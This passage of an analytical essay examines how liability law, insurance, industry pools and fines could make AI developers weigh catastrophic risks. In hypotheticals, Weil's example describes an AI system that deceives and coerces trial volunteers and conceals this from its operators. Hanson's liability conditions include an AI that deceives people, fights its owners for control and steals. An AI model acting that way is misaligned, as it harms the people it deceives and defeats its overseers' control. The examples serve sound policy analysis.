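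Caring about other people lowers the risk he will accept, but expected deaths remain high unless he cares about a great many people. If he values the lives of 20 relatives and friends as highly as his own, his limit falls to about 0.05 percent, which still means almost four million expected deaths. He may also expect advanced AI to cure diseases that would otherwise kill him or his family. If so, delay also puts him or his family at risk, and his limit rises.

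Competition raises the limit further, because the founder could fear extinction and still see little point in stopping alone. If a rival will soon release a similar system anyway, waiting might remove only a tenth of the added danger. He would still give up $100 million by waiting, so he would release the model at any added risk below 10 percent.

The threat of losing money can encourage caution even when the worst outcome would kill the decision-maker. A founder who dismisses the risk of extinction may still fear paying for a $50 billion accident, and take precautions that help prevent both.

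### Shareholders with little left to lose

Michael Jensen and William Meckling showed in *Theory of the Firm* (1976) how shareholders can profit from risks that make a company less valuable overall. Limited liability makes a share resemble a *call option*, the right to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders can in effect buy the company's assets by paying its debts. If the assets are worth more than the debts, shareholders keep the difference, and if not, they can leave the assets to the creditors.

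Suppose a company owes its lenders $100 million. A safe project would leave it with $110 million, of which the owners would keep $10 million. A risky project has an even chance of leaving it with $200 million or nothing. The risky project produces $100 million on average, $10 million less than the safe one. But the owners expect to receive $50 million from it, five times as much as from the safe project, because the lenders bear most of the loss if it fails.

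If a developer that was about to run out of money released a poorly tested model to save itself, its owners would benefit if the model succeeded, but if it failed, the developer might have nothing left to compensate the people it injured. Lenders who foresee such a gamble can forbid it in the loan agreement, an option bystanders don't have.

The temptation is much weaker at a company with a lot to lose. If the borrower in the example also had $1 billion in other assets that the lenders could claim, the owners would bear the whole loss and prefer the safe project. OpenAI's operating losses bring it closer than Anthropic to having nothing to lose, but it is still far from that point, since it hopes investors will value it at $1.25 trillion. A smaller developer could have nothing left to lose after one failed fundraising round.

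### Investors who own the whole market

Many pension funds and index funds own a small part of almost every listed company. Economists call them *universal owners*. If an AI catastrophe damaged the wider economy, these investors would lose money on their other shares too, so their loss could be several times what they had invested in the developer.

This can reverse the decision about the $20 billion precaution. An investor with 1 percent of the developer's shares would bear $200 million of the annual cost. Halving the 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe would save that investor $75 million a year in expected losses on the shares. Suppose the catastrophe would also take $8 trillion off the value of other companies, and the investor owns 1 percent of those as well. The precaution would then save the investor another $400 million a year, for a total of $475 million. The investor would come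 out ahead as long as other companies stood to lose more than $2.5 trillion.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimated that an AI catastrophe could do about $100 billion of direct damage but cost the economy trillions, according to PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026). For the larger figure, the company assumed that insurers would withdraw cover, businesses would use less AI and investors would leave the industry. The company sells AI insurance, so it benefits if people take the danger seriously.

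A universal owner also has less to gain from a race between developers. If Anthropic takes $100 billion of value from Alphabet by releasing a model first, an investor who owns 1 percent of each company ends up no richer.

However, the people who run these funds receive only a tiny part of the benefit. A manager who charges 0.05 percent a year would earn about $240,000 in annual fees on the $475 million that the precaution saves. Competing funds that hold the same shares would benefit equally without doing the work. Even a fund that fully pursued its investors' financial interests would count only damage to its investments. Deaths among people who own no shares would matter to it mainly because they reduce sales and production.

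Climate change provides most of the evidence on whether universal owners act. José Azar and colleagues found in *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (2021) that companies tended to have lower emissions after BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street held more of their shares. This is a correlation, so the companies might have cut emissions anyway. In 2021, the same three managers' votes also helped a small fund, Engine No. 1, win three seats on ExxonMobil's board. But Engine No. 1 argued that Exxon was earning poor returns as well as neglecting climate change, so the managers may have voted only to raise the value of their Exxon shares. In 2024, the fund businesses of State Street and JPMorgan left Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that pressed large polluters to change.

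Investors have had less success at technology companies that their founders control. For years Meta resisted activist shareholders' attempts to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, The Straits Times notes, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. Mark Zuckerberg has extra voting rights at Meta, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* points out, so other shareholders could not simply outvote him.

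### Founder control and public benefit at Anthropic

Anthropic's founders own only about a tenth of the company, but they vote through a special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters. The seven founders decide by majority how to use it, so any four of them can outvote all public investors combined, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. The share carries no right to profits, so the extra votes don't increase what the founders stand to lose.

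The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects and removes a majority of the board. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, so they should not be tempted to accept more risk for a higher share price, but the threat of a lower one will not make them careful either. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust cannot dismiss Dario Amodei directly, though the directors it appoints could. Mowshowitz concludes on thezvi that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He thinks the trust is good for governing a company but does not think it is designed for AI safety.

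Anthropic is also a *public benefit corporation*, a type of company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests, the interests of people the company affects, and a stated public purpose. This gives the directors a stronger legal basis for buying the $20 billion precaution. Anthropic has warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares as a result.

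But the law permits the directors to strike this balance more than it compels them to. Under Delaware law, shareholders with a large enough holding can sue if directors ignore the balance, but members of the public cannot. If four founders decided that the best way to benefit humanity was to build advanced AI before anyone else, the company's stated purpose would probably not stop them.

The structure protects the founders both from investors who want quick profits and from a universal owner who wants more care. It also leaves competition in place. By Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it did not use its AI to help build better AI, and it will not slow frontier development alone. It later decided to postpone pretraining by at least six weeks, which shows that it will accept some delay without waiting for others. A much longer delay would be a harder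 test, because Anthropic has to keep paying for computers whether or not it has a new model to sell.

None of these arrangements changes what victims could collect. A public benefit corporation's shareholders have the same limited liability as other shareholders, and the trust has no fund for compensation. Anthropic's structure helps only if the people in control choose to take more care than the company's finances alone would justify.

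### Governments and the expectation of rescue

A government can lose more from a catastrophe than any developer could. The American federal government collects about 17 percent of national output in tax. At that rate, the $7.6 trillion of lost output in the coronavirus estimate would reduce its revenue by about $1.3 trillion, slightly more than the valuation OpenAI is seeking. It would also have to pay for emergency services and help for the victims.

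The officials who decide do not personally bear these losses. A disaster could lose them an election, but it could also come after they have left office, whereas voters may blame them immediately for slower growth. They may also fear falling behind China. President Trump rejected calls to slow AI development in September 2026, and his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted more American open-source models to compete with Chinese ones, according to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*.

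A developer that expects the government to rescue it has less reason to avoid failure. Trout says this requires a disaster large enough to bring an emergency response and an industry too important for the government to let fail. He thinks AI meets the first condition until experts can rule out more of the catastrophic risks they warn about. He thinks it is increasingly likely to meet the second, because American administrations of both parties have treated AI as vital to the economy and national security.

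The government could help a developer without taking it over in bankruptcy. Trout's examples include containing the damage, paying victims, and giving the developer cheap loans or government contracts to speed its recovery. He looked briefly at the Deepwater Horizon spill and found that BP had received little such help, although it relied on the government's emergency response. A public backlash would also make a rescue less likely, because a government that is closing down an industry has less reason to rescue its companies.

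A rescue weakens the owners' incentive to prevent a catastrophe only to the extent that it lets them keep some of their company's value. Suppose the owners of a $1.5 trillion company see a 40 percent chance that the government would save it after a catastrophe and leave them half of its value. Their expected loss from a catastrophe falls to $1.2 trillion, and the precaution that was worth $7.5 billion a year to them is now worth $6 billion. If the government compensated the victims but left the shareholders with nothing, the precaution would still be worth $7.5 billion. After Fukushima, the Japanese state left TEPCO's old shareholders a reduced stake.

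By October 2026 some industry officials were openly asking for a federal *backstop*, a promise to cover losses above a set amount, Hindustan Times reported. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) recommends that Congress prepare one but wait for better data on losses before putting it into effect. Its author, Gregory Allen, wants losses to be paid from private money first. He cites a sketch by insurers and AI researchers in which companies keep about $500 million of the risk, an industry fund covers losses in the low tens of billions, and the government pays only beyond that. Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored the research and promotes another of Allen's recommendations, the licensing of independent verifiers.

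Under the terrorism insurance programme that Congress created in 2002, insurers pay a deductible, and after a large enough attack the government pays most of the rest. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, credit the programme with avoiding improvised bailouts. Below certain limits, the Treasury has to recover much or all of its money through surcharges on commercial insurance policyholders in general. If Congress copied this for AI, careful companies would help to pay for a careless one. Allen notes that the insurers and researchers behind the AI sketch regard the terrorism programme as a subsidy that has encouraged risk-taking.

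A government backstop need not reduce what a developer stands to lose. If the government paid victims quickly and then claimed the money back from the developer, the owners would lose as much as before. But if Congress capped what the developer owed at the $500 million plus a tenth of a $20 billion industry fund, damages would cost it at most $2.5 billion. Any further incentive to prevent harm would have to come from lost business or government penalties.

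The federal government has not decided how much developers should owe for harm. In March 2026 the White House proposed limiting state penalties on developers when other people use their models unlawfully, according to Mondaq's *White House AI Framework Stakes Out National Policy Position* (2026). In September Bessent told Congress not to give AI companies "a blank check on liability", and said they were asking for an exemption. FedScoop reports that OpenAI had backed an Illinois bill to limit liability, whereas Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver to let companies hold certain safety discussions. The White House proposal would reduce what developers could lose from misuse, which gives honest customers less reason to leave than other kinds of harm to bystanders do.

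## Proposals to make developers face the losses above the limit

If a developer worth $1.5 trillion caused a $15 trillion catastrophe, its owners would bear at most a tenth of the cost. Lawyers and economists have proposed several ways to make developers take the rest into account. A court could order a developer to pay extra damages for a small accident that might have been far worse. The law could make rivals or shareholders pay what the company cannot, or collect money before any harm occurs. The government could also require precautions.

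### Punitive damages for near misses

A developer can usually afford to compensate the victims of a small accident, even if it could never compensate the victims of a catastrophe. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, wants courts to use small accidents to charge developers for the catastrophes they risked. Courts would do this by awarding *punitive damages*, which a defendant pays on top of the victim's compensation.

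His example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial of a risky drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and conceals this from its operators. The drug causes 100 participants $100,000 of harm each. A court finds that releasing the system also created a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, which is an expected cost of $2 billion. Punitive damages of that amount are divided among the participants, so each receives $20 million as well as $100,000 in compensation.

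Weil gives a formula for one plaintiff's punitive damages, S, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

N is the expected harm for which victims could never collect compensation, CP is the plaintiff's own compensable harm, and CT is the total compensable harm. In the example, N is $2 billion and each participant's share, CP/CT, is one hundredth.

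EP is an *elasticity* that measures how closely the plaintiff's injury is connected to the catastrophic risk. If precautions that halve the plaintiff's expected harm would also halve the catastrophic risk, EP is 1. If they would lower that risk by only 10 percent, EP is 0.2. EA is the average elasticity across all compensable harm.

The elasticities direct the money to the most revealing cases. Suppose the same system also did $10 million of harm by giving patients careless medical advice, and that fixing this fault would not help prevent a catastrophe. The elasticity is 0 for those patients and 1 for the trial participants, so the average is 0.5. Each participant now accounts for only a two-hundredth of the compensable harm but still receives $20 million, because their elasticity is twice the average. The patients receive only compensation.

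Weil suggests estimating N from evaluations of the model. If tests showed a 10 percent chance that the model could cause a particular catastrophe, and a 2 percent chance that it would do so if it could, the probability of that catastrophe would be 0.2 percent, as in the drug trial. Adding the probabilities of several such routes to catastrophe gives a lower limit for N, since testers will miss some routes. The estimate should use only what the developer knew, or should have known, when it trained or released the model.

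This would solve the problem of the loss ceiling by charging the developer for the risk it created in cases where it can still pay. The company in the earlier example has a 1 percent chance each year of causing $15 trillion of harm, so N is $150 billion a year. A $20 billion precaution that halves the risk would cut N by $75 billion. The company would buy it if it expected to pay for all of N in court.

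But the company will expect to pay $150 billion a year on average only if near misses are common enough. If it has a near miss in one year out of ten, a court would have to award $1.5 trillion after each one, which is everything the company is worth. If near misses were rarer, the necessary award would exceed the loss ceiling. In general, the ratio of near misses to catastrophes has to be at least the harm from a catastrophe divided by the company's value. That number is 10 in this example, and 78 for Anthropic and a catastrophe that kills ten million people.

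Weil's drug-trial award doesn't account for the chance that the lawsuit never happens. If the chance of that lawsuit were one in ten, a developer deciding whether to release the system would expect punitive damages of $200 million, a tenth of the expected catastrophic harm. The formula can correct for this if CT is the harm that the developer could have expected before release. CT would then be $1 million instead of $10 million, which would make each participant's award ten times larger. But Weil proposes estimating CT from the harm the system actually did.

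### Objections to Weil's proposal

American courts would probably not adopt the proposal on their own. They normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and Weil accepts that plaintiffs could rarely prove either in a case of AI harm. The Supreme Court also held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy the constitutional guarantee of due process. Nine times the compensation in the drug trial would be $90 million, less than a twentieth of the $2 billion.

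Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, objects that Weil's use of punitive damages has no precedent and would require changing all of accident law. Weil told Filan that a state legislature could remove the malice requirement for punitive damages. A statute would also warn developers in advance what they might owe, which could partly address the due process concern. Weil thinks judges are less likely to make the change. The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes liability, and courts did not follow them.

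Juries would also have to estimate very small probabilities. If one expert put the chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe at 0.2 percent and another put it at one in a million, the punitive damages could be $2 billion under the first estimate or $1 million under the second. Trout expects such estimates to vary so much that developers would learn little about which risks to reduce, and might decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety measures.

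Weil replies that awards only have to be about right on average, because developers respond to what they expect to pay. He adds that any policy on AI risk depends on a similar estimate, and that a jury would make its estimate after seeing how the system failed. This answers the worry about random error but is less convincing about errors that most juries share. If jurors generally see AI catastrophes as science fiction, or are angry enough to accept the highest figure they hear, the average will be wrong too.

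The proposal also gives a developer a reason to prevent the injuries that warn of a catastrophe without making the catastrophe less likely. Suppose the developer of the drug-trial system cuts the number of injured participants from 100 to 50 but leaves the risk of catastrophe unchanged. It still pays $2 billion in total, or $40 million to each injured participant. But if it prevents every injury, nobody can sue and it pays nothing. It could therefore save $2 billion by training the system not to deceive volunteers, even if the underlying fault remained.

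In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil acknowledges this danger and responds that the formula should give heavy weight to the elasticities. The elasticities can help a court choose among the cases before it, but there is no case if nobody was hurt. For the same reason, the scheme would miss catastrophes that no smaller accident preceded.

Weil would combine punitive damages with strict liability. Nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably safe, so he thinks plaintiffs suing for negligence would struggle to name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. He also thinks courts in negligence cases pay too little attention to whether a company should have built a system at all. After a road accident, for example, they consider whether the driver was speeding but not whether the trip was worth the risk.

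In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ramakrishnan defends the negligence standard. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to use, and he thinks courts could treat the release of a dangerous AI model the same way. He also repeats Shavell's point that a company facing bankruptcy gains more from taking care under negligence, because care can free it from liability altogether. That advantage would matter less if punitive damages worked as Weil intends, because developers would then pay for catastrophic risk in cases they could afford.

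### Hanson's foom liability

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a simpler version in 2023, in a blog post called *Foom Liability*. "Foom" is a nickname for a scenario in which an AI system rapidly improves itself, escapes its owners' control and kills everyone. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but he wanted a policy that would help a lot if the danger is real and cost little if it isn't. He expects many near misses for every extreme case, so he would make developers strictly liable for them, require insurance, and set total damages by a formula:

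D = (M + H) × F^N

H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers would choose M (above zero) and F (above one). N, which has a different meaning from Weil's N, is the number of these eight conditions that contributed to the harm:

- the system was improving itself
- it acted as an agent
- it could do a wide range of tasks
- it deceived people intentionally
- its owners monitored it negligently
- its values changed greatly
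- it fought its owners for control of itself
- it stole other people's property

Suppose M is $10 million and F is 3, and four of the conditions contributed to the $10 million of harm in the drug trial. The developer owes $20 million times 81, or $1.62 billion, which is close to Weil's figure. With three conditions it would owe $540 million, and with five it would owe $4.86 billion.

A jury using this formula would not have to estimate the probability of a catastrophe. Weil told Filan that the jury would still need a lot of discretion, because many of the conditions are matters of degree. For example, a system may be partly improving itself, and the damages would be three times as high if the jury decided that this counted. He also sees no reason to give every condition the same weight.

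The formula also works poorly for misuse. Suppose a criminal uses an AI model in a failed attempt to make a dangerous virus and does $10 million of harm. Only two conditions might apply, the wide range of tasks and the negligent monitoring, so the developer would owe $180 million. Yet the attempt may have come closer to a catastrophe than the drug trial did.

Hanson later added that most of the extra money should go to a much wider group than the victims. In Weil's example, someone who suffered $100,000 of harm would receive $20.1 million, which could tempt people to exaggerate an injury or seek one. Sending the punitive part to a public fund would avoid this without changing what the developer pays. But victims and their lawyers would still need a share large enough to make a difficult lawsuit worth bringing.

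### Making rivals pay

Friedman proposed that if a developer caused a catastrophe and ran out of money, the rest of the industry would cover the remaining damages, with each company paying in proportion to how risky it was. He modelled the proposal on American state funds that protect policyholders when an insurance company fails.

If rivals had to cover the losses a company couldn't pay, victims would collect more and developers would have a financial reason to watch each other. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion has a 1 percent yearly chance of causing $5 trillion of harm, and a precaution costing $20 billion a year would halve that chance. The precaution would cut the company's own expected losses by only $7.5 billion a year, so it would refuse. But its rivals would owe the other $3.5 trillion, so the precaution would cut their expected losses by $17.5 billion a year. The combined saving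 of $25 billion is more than the precaution costs, so the developers would all gain from an agreement to adopt it.

The scheme works only through such agreements, because the company that causes the harm still can't lose more than its own value. Friedman suggests shared safety standards, independent audits and joint research on making AI systems behave as intended. He thinks these could survive a challenge under competition law, but he would add an explicit exemption. Even with an exemption, a developer might refuse to show rivals its most valuable secrets, or suspect that they were using safety as an excuse to slow it down.

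Friedman's method of dividing the bill could also weaken the incentive. He would estimate a developer's riskiness from its computing power, model size and AI revenue, which mostly measure how big the developer is. A company that doubled its spending on security would owe the same share unless the formula also counted its precautions.

Some harms would cost more than the whole industry could pay. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet together are worth about $6.9 trillion by the earlier figures, which is less than half of the $16 trillion pandemic estimate and about 5 percent of the loss from ten million deaths. Including other large companies would raise the total, but the companies could not all sell assets at once for anything like their current value. A catastrophe could also lower the value of every AI company just when they had to pay, as the backlash after Three Mile Island hurt the whole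 nuclear industry.

Friedman would normally make rivals pay only after the responsible company had run out of money. If they started paying sooner, that company would lose less and might take more risks. But he would allow exceptions, for example if a failing developer was close to an important advance in safety or if a foreign competitor might buy its assets. The rivals' payments could be loans that the responsible company had to repay, which would limit the damage to its incentives.

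### Making shareholders and directors pay

Hansmann and Kraakman's 1991 proposal would let victims collect from shareholders' personal wealth. Each shareholder would owe unpaid damages in proportion to the shares they held. If victims of a $15 trillion catastrophe collected $1.5 trillion from the company, someone who had $10,000 of its shares would owe another $90,000.

This proposal directly raises the limit on losses, but mainly for investors who have put a small part of their wealth into the company. A founder with $20 billion in shares would owe $180 billion and would almost certainly go bankrupt, so the founder's losses would still be capped. A pension fund that owned 1 percent of the company would owe $135 billion and, if it could pay, would have a strong reason to demand precautions or sell its shares.

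The people who bought those shares might be beyond the reach of American courts, or have too little wealth to be worth suing. The investors with the least reason to care about catastrophic losses would then tend to end up holding the shares. Even if courts could reach everyone, lawmakers would have to accept that a single accident could ruin ordinary savers who had no influence over the company.

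Ramakrishnan suggests a narrower form of personal liability. After a catastrophe, officers and directors would have to pay if their company had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate the relevant risks. They could also have to pay if the company had left out a precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the harm. Their wealth would add little to what victims could collect. But the people who make the decisions could protect themselves by ordering an audit or copying a rival's safeguard, which would cost them far less than bankruptcy.

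Personal liability should influence directors even when the possible harm is thousands of times their wealth, for the same reason that a negligence rule works better than strict liability for a company that can't pay. It would do less to encourage precautions that no developer has adopted yet. Directors' insurance could also weaken its effect, unless the law prevented insurers from paying these claims.

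### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

Insurance can make a company pay for a risk before anything goes wrong. In Shavell's accident example, a company with assets of 50 takes no care, because an accident that does 100 of harm can cost it only 50.

Suppose the law requires that company to insure the whole 100, and the insurer can see how careful it is. A fair premium is the probability of an accident times 100, which is 15 without care, 10 with moderate care and 8 with high care. Adding the cost of care (3 for moderate, 6 for high) gives totals of 15, 13 and 14. The company therefore chooses moderate care despite its lack of assets, and this is also the best choice for society as a whole.

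If the insurer can't observe care, however, it charges 15 whatever the company does, so the company gains nothing by spending 3 on care. Insurance can then reduce care. An uninsured company with assets of 80 would take moderate care, because spending 3 lowers its expected payment from 12 to 8, but it takes none once it is insured at a fixed premium. Shavell (2005) therefore favours compulsory insurance only where insurers can judge how careful their customers are.

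The alternative is to bar companies with too few assets. In this example, requiring assets above 60 would be enough to produce moderate care. But the rule would also exclude smaller companies whose work is worth more than all its costs, including accidents. If a company with assets of 50 could do something worth 20 to society at a total cost of 13, society would lose 7 by barring the company.

A company needs at least $4 trillion at stake for the $20 billion precaution to be worth buying. A minimum asset rule set at that level would leave very few AI companies and would exclude both Anthropic and OpenAI. A much lower minimum could make sense, to stop a developer worth $10 billion from releasing a model that could easily do $50 billion of damage.

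Weil would require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that could neither buy this insurance nor raise enough money to insure itself would not be allowed to release its model. He told Filan that this would give the insurer, a more cautious company, a say in whether to release the model, which would help when founders underestimate the danger.

The largest insurance policies pay out about $20 billion. If the law required developers to carry that much cover, a company with a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe would pay a premium of at least $200 million a year. Halving the risk would save it about $100 million a year, which would hardly influence a decision about a precaution that costs $20 billion. If the law required $15 trillion of cover, no insurer could sell it, so the requirement would amount to a ban.

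So compulsory insurance would mostly help with accidents that insurers can pay for and with developers too small to pay for such accidents alone. The Texas bonds worked for those reasons. Insurers could still help prevent larger catastrophes if they inspected developers closely and if the same faults caused both large and small accidents.

### Whether insurers would improve safety

In his 2025 paper, Trout recommended a narrow insurance requirement that covers catastrophes but not routine accidents. He wanted it to encourage a specialist insurer or a *mutual*, which is an insurer that its customers own. A mutual's members would all pay for one member's carelessness, which gives them the same reason to inspect each other as Friedman's proposal does. Trout would not let a developer meet the requirement through an insurance company that it owned alone, since that would leave the risk with the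 developer.

Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff use the record of cyber insurance in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2026) to argue against relying on liability and insurance to make AI safe. In earlier research with Daniel Woods, *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, they interviewed more than 60 people who deal with cyberattacks. They found that lawyers often ran the investigation after an attack to keep the findings out of court. To protect this secrecy, lawyers told technical experts not to recommend better defences and limited who could read their conclusions. Insurers therefore learned less about which defences worked.

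Developers' lawyers would have the same reason to control what insurers learned after an AI accident, and more money would be at stake. Cyber insurers had many claims to study, whereas an insurer of AI catastrophes would start with none. Trout's specialist insurer might still do better, because it would have only a few customers and could inspect each one before an accident. An insurance contract could also require the developer to share its test results and report near misses, although a mutual's members might prefer not to put embarrassing findings in writing.

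### The American nuclear scheme

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 originally combined private insurance for American nuclear plants with a government promise to cover damage above the insured amount, up to a limit. In 1975 Congress added a requirement that reactor owners jointly pay for further cover after an accident. The owner of a large nuclear plant must now carry $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million for each reactor, in instalments of roughly $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors, the insurance and contributions together come to around $16 billion.

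Above that amount, the industry owes nothing. Congress has promised to consider what else to do for victims, but it has not set money aside. Japan's official cost estimate for Fukushima, about $160 billion at 2023 exchange rates, is ten times the size of the American fund. About a third of the Japanese figure is for dismantling the damaged reactors, which the American fund doesn't cover, but the rest is still more than six times the fund's size.

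The second layer is a capped version of Friedman's proposal. It gives owners a reason to watch each other, but it also protects the owner that has the accident. In a $16 billion accident, the responsible owner's contribution for one reactor would be about 1 percent of the damages. The law therefore relies heavily on other pressures to prevent accidents, such as the owner's loss of the plant and safety regulators' power to close it beforehand.

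Matthew van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung suggested in 2024 that the scheme might be a good model for AI. Weil answered that capping liability makes sense for nuclear power because regulators know how to make a plant safe. He argued that no regulator can write rules that would make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the whole risk, so that they have a reason to look for better precautions.

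### A government insurer that charges for risk

Trout proposed in 2024 that the government should insure developers against disasters too large for private insurers. Every developer that trained a model above a certain size would have to pay a fee based on risk for each training run. He criticized the nuclear scheme for basing the government's fees on a reactor's maximum power, because an owner could lower the fee by building a smaller reactor but not by running a reactor more carefully.

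The fee avoids the limit on the developer's losses because the developer pays in advance for the risk of a catastrophe. If a model had a 1 percent chance of doing $15 trillion of harm, the fee would be $150 billion. A $20 billion precaution that halved the risk would cut the fee by $75 billion, so the developer would take it. The fee wouldn't depend on a near miss happening first, and the developer couldn't avoid paying by going bankrupt later.

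But a $150 billion fee is almost twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in October 2026, so a developer charged that much would have to make its model safer or not train it. In Shavell's terms, the fee stops a company from taking up an activity that does more harm than good. If the true risk were 1 in 10,000, the correct fee would be $1.5 billion, and charging $150 billion would be a serious mistake.

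To estimate the risk, Trout would survey experts every year, including people at the developers, and pay them through a method called the *Bayesian Truth Serum*. Each expert answers a question and predicts how others will answer. Experts earn the most for answers that are more common than the group predicted. Suppose the group predicts that 15 percent of experts will say the risk is above 1 percent, but 30 percent say so. Those experts earn a bonus, and the rest do not, because their answer was less common than predicted.

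The method encourages honesty because people who hold a view usually expect it to be more common than other people do. An expert's own opinion is therefore the best guess at which answer will be surprisingly common. But a developer has a stronger reason to understate the risk, since its fee depends on the result. Trout would leave out a developer's answers when setting that developer's fee, make sure most of the experts were independent, and fine anyone who colluded.

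Honest experts could still be wrong, because nobody has data on AI catastrophes. The survey would also have to cover each developer's precautions. One of Trout's sample questions is how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of computing power. A fee based only on answers to such questions would have the same fault as the nuclear fee, because it would reward developers for building smaller models but not for taking more care.

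Trout wants to spend some of the fees on safety research that all developers can use. The government would add to developers' contributions under a rule called *quadratic financing*, which favours projects with many supporters. The total for a project is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If one developer gives $4 million, the project gets $4 million, but if four developers give $1 million each, it gets $16 million, of which the government pays $12 million. Because there are so few developers, they could easily agree to support each other's projects, so this scheme too would need strong protection against collusion.

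He also accepts that neither a government nor a company could pay compensation for human extinction. The fee could still discourage developers from risking extinction, because they would pay it beforehand.

### Rules that apply before an accident

Governments can also require precautions directly. In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell compares this approach with liability. Liability has the advantage that companies usually know more than regulators about their own risks and costs. But it fails when a company can't pay for the harm or is likely to escape a lawsuit. A safety rule doesn't depend on what the company could pay afterwards.

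Suppose one developer has a 1 percent yearly risk of causing a $15 trillion catastrophe and another has a 0.1 percent risk. A $20 billion precaution would halve either risk, so it's worth $75 billion a year to society at the first developer but only $7.5 billion at the second. If both could pay for the harm, liability would lead only the first to buy the precaution. Since neither can pay that much, liability doesn't lead either of them to buy it. A regulator who can't tell them apart does better to require the precaution from both, for a net gain of $42.5 billion, even though this wastes $12.5 billion at the safer one.

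Shavell finds that it's often best to combine rules with liability, and that the rules can then be less strict than they would need to be alone. The rules set a minimum, and liability gives the more dangerous companies a reason to exceed it. Liability is only a weak incentive to prevent harms far above the loss ceiling, so the rules covering those harms have to be stricter.

Ramakrishnan's further reason for rules is that liability can discourage developers from looking for dangers, because evidence that a company knew about a risk helps plaintiffs claim punitive damages. He would let courts award extra damages against developers that fail to investigate or disclose harm, but he doubts this would be enough. He also warns that a developer facing a ruinous lawsuit might race ahead with a riskier model, hoping to earn enough to survive. In 2024 he called accident law the best way to regulate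 AI. He now thinks highly dangerous capabilities are emerging and the law should require developers to investigate their risks, with independent experts checking the work.

Weil doubts that regulators understand the technology well enough. He thinks they can enforce safety practices that companies already know, but can't make companies search for new ones. This is a stronger argument against detailed technical rules than against the kind Ramakrishnan wants, because a regulator can require tests, protect people who report problems and let outsiders see the results without knowing how to fix a model.

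### Penalties in California, New York and Europe

Several governments have already passed laws on catastrophic risks from AI. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage these risks and to report serious safety incidents. New York's similar RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce large-scale risks.

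The table compares the maximum fines with Anthropic's market value of $1.66 trillion. The European figure assumes a year's revenue of $81 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of Anthropic's value |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.00006% |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.0002% |
| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | 0.15% |

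A regulator can fine a company for breaking a rule before any catastrophe happens, so the fine doesn't have to match the harm a catastrophe would cause. It only has to exceed what the company gains by breaking the rule, after allowing for the chance of getting away with it. The $20 billion precaution saves the $1.5 trillion company's owners $7.5 billion a year, so they gain $12.5 billion by leaving it out. If the law required the precaution, the yearly fine would have to exceed $12.5 billion if regulators caught every violation, or $25 billion if they caught half.

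The European maximum would be about $2.4 billion for Anthropic and $12 billion for Alphabet, which had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025. Fines of that size could make many cheaper precautions worthwhile. The American fines are too small to have this effect on their own. In the earlier example of a hidden near miss with a 50 percent chance of discovery, the developer was better off being honest only if the extra penalty exceeded $10 billion, which is 10,000 times California's maximum for one violation.

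The laws can still affect developers in other ways. Customers may react to an official finding that a company concealed an incident. Weil told Filan that breaking a regulatory requirement can automatically count as negligence, which would help victims win damages. The European Commission can restrict a model or order its developer to withdraw it from the market, and losing European customers would cost a large developer far more than the fine.

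SB 3444, the Illinois bill that OpenAI backed, would reduce what developers could lose. It would protect them from liability for mass deaths or at least $1 billion of damage, even if they had been careless, as long as they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Suppose a catastrophe drove away customers who accounted for 60 percent of a $1.5 trillion company's value. Without damages to pay, its owners would lose $900 billion instead of the full $1.5 trillion, so the $20 billion precaution would be worth $4.5 billion a year to them instead of $7.5 billion.

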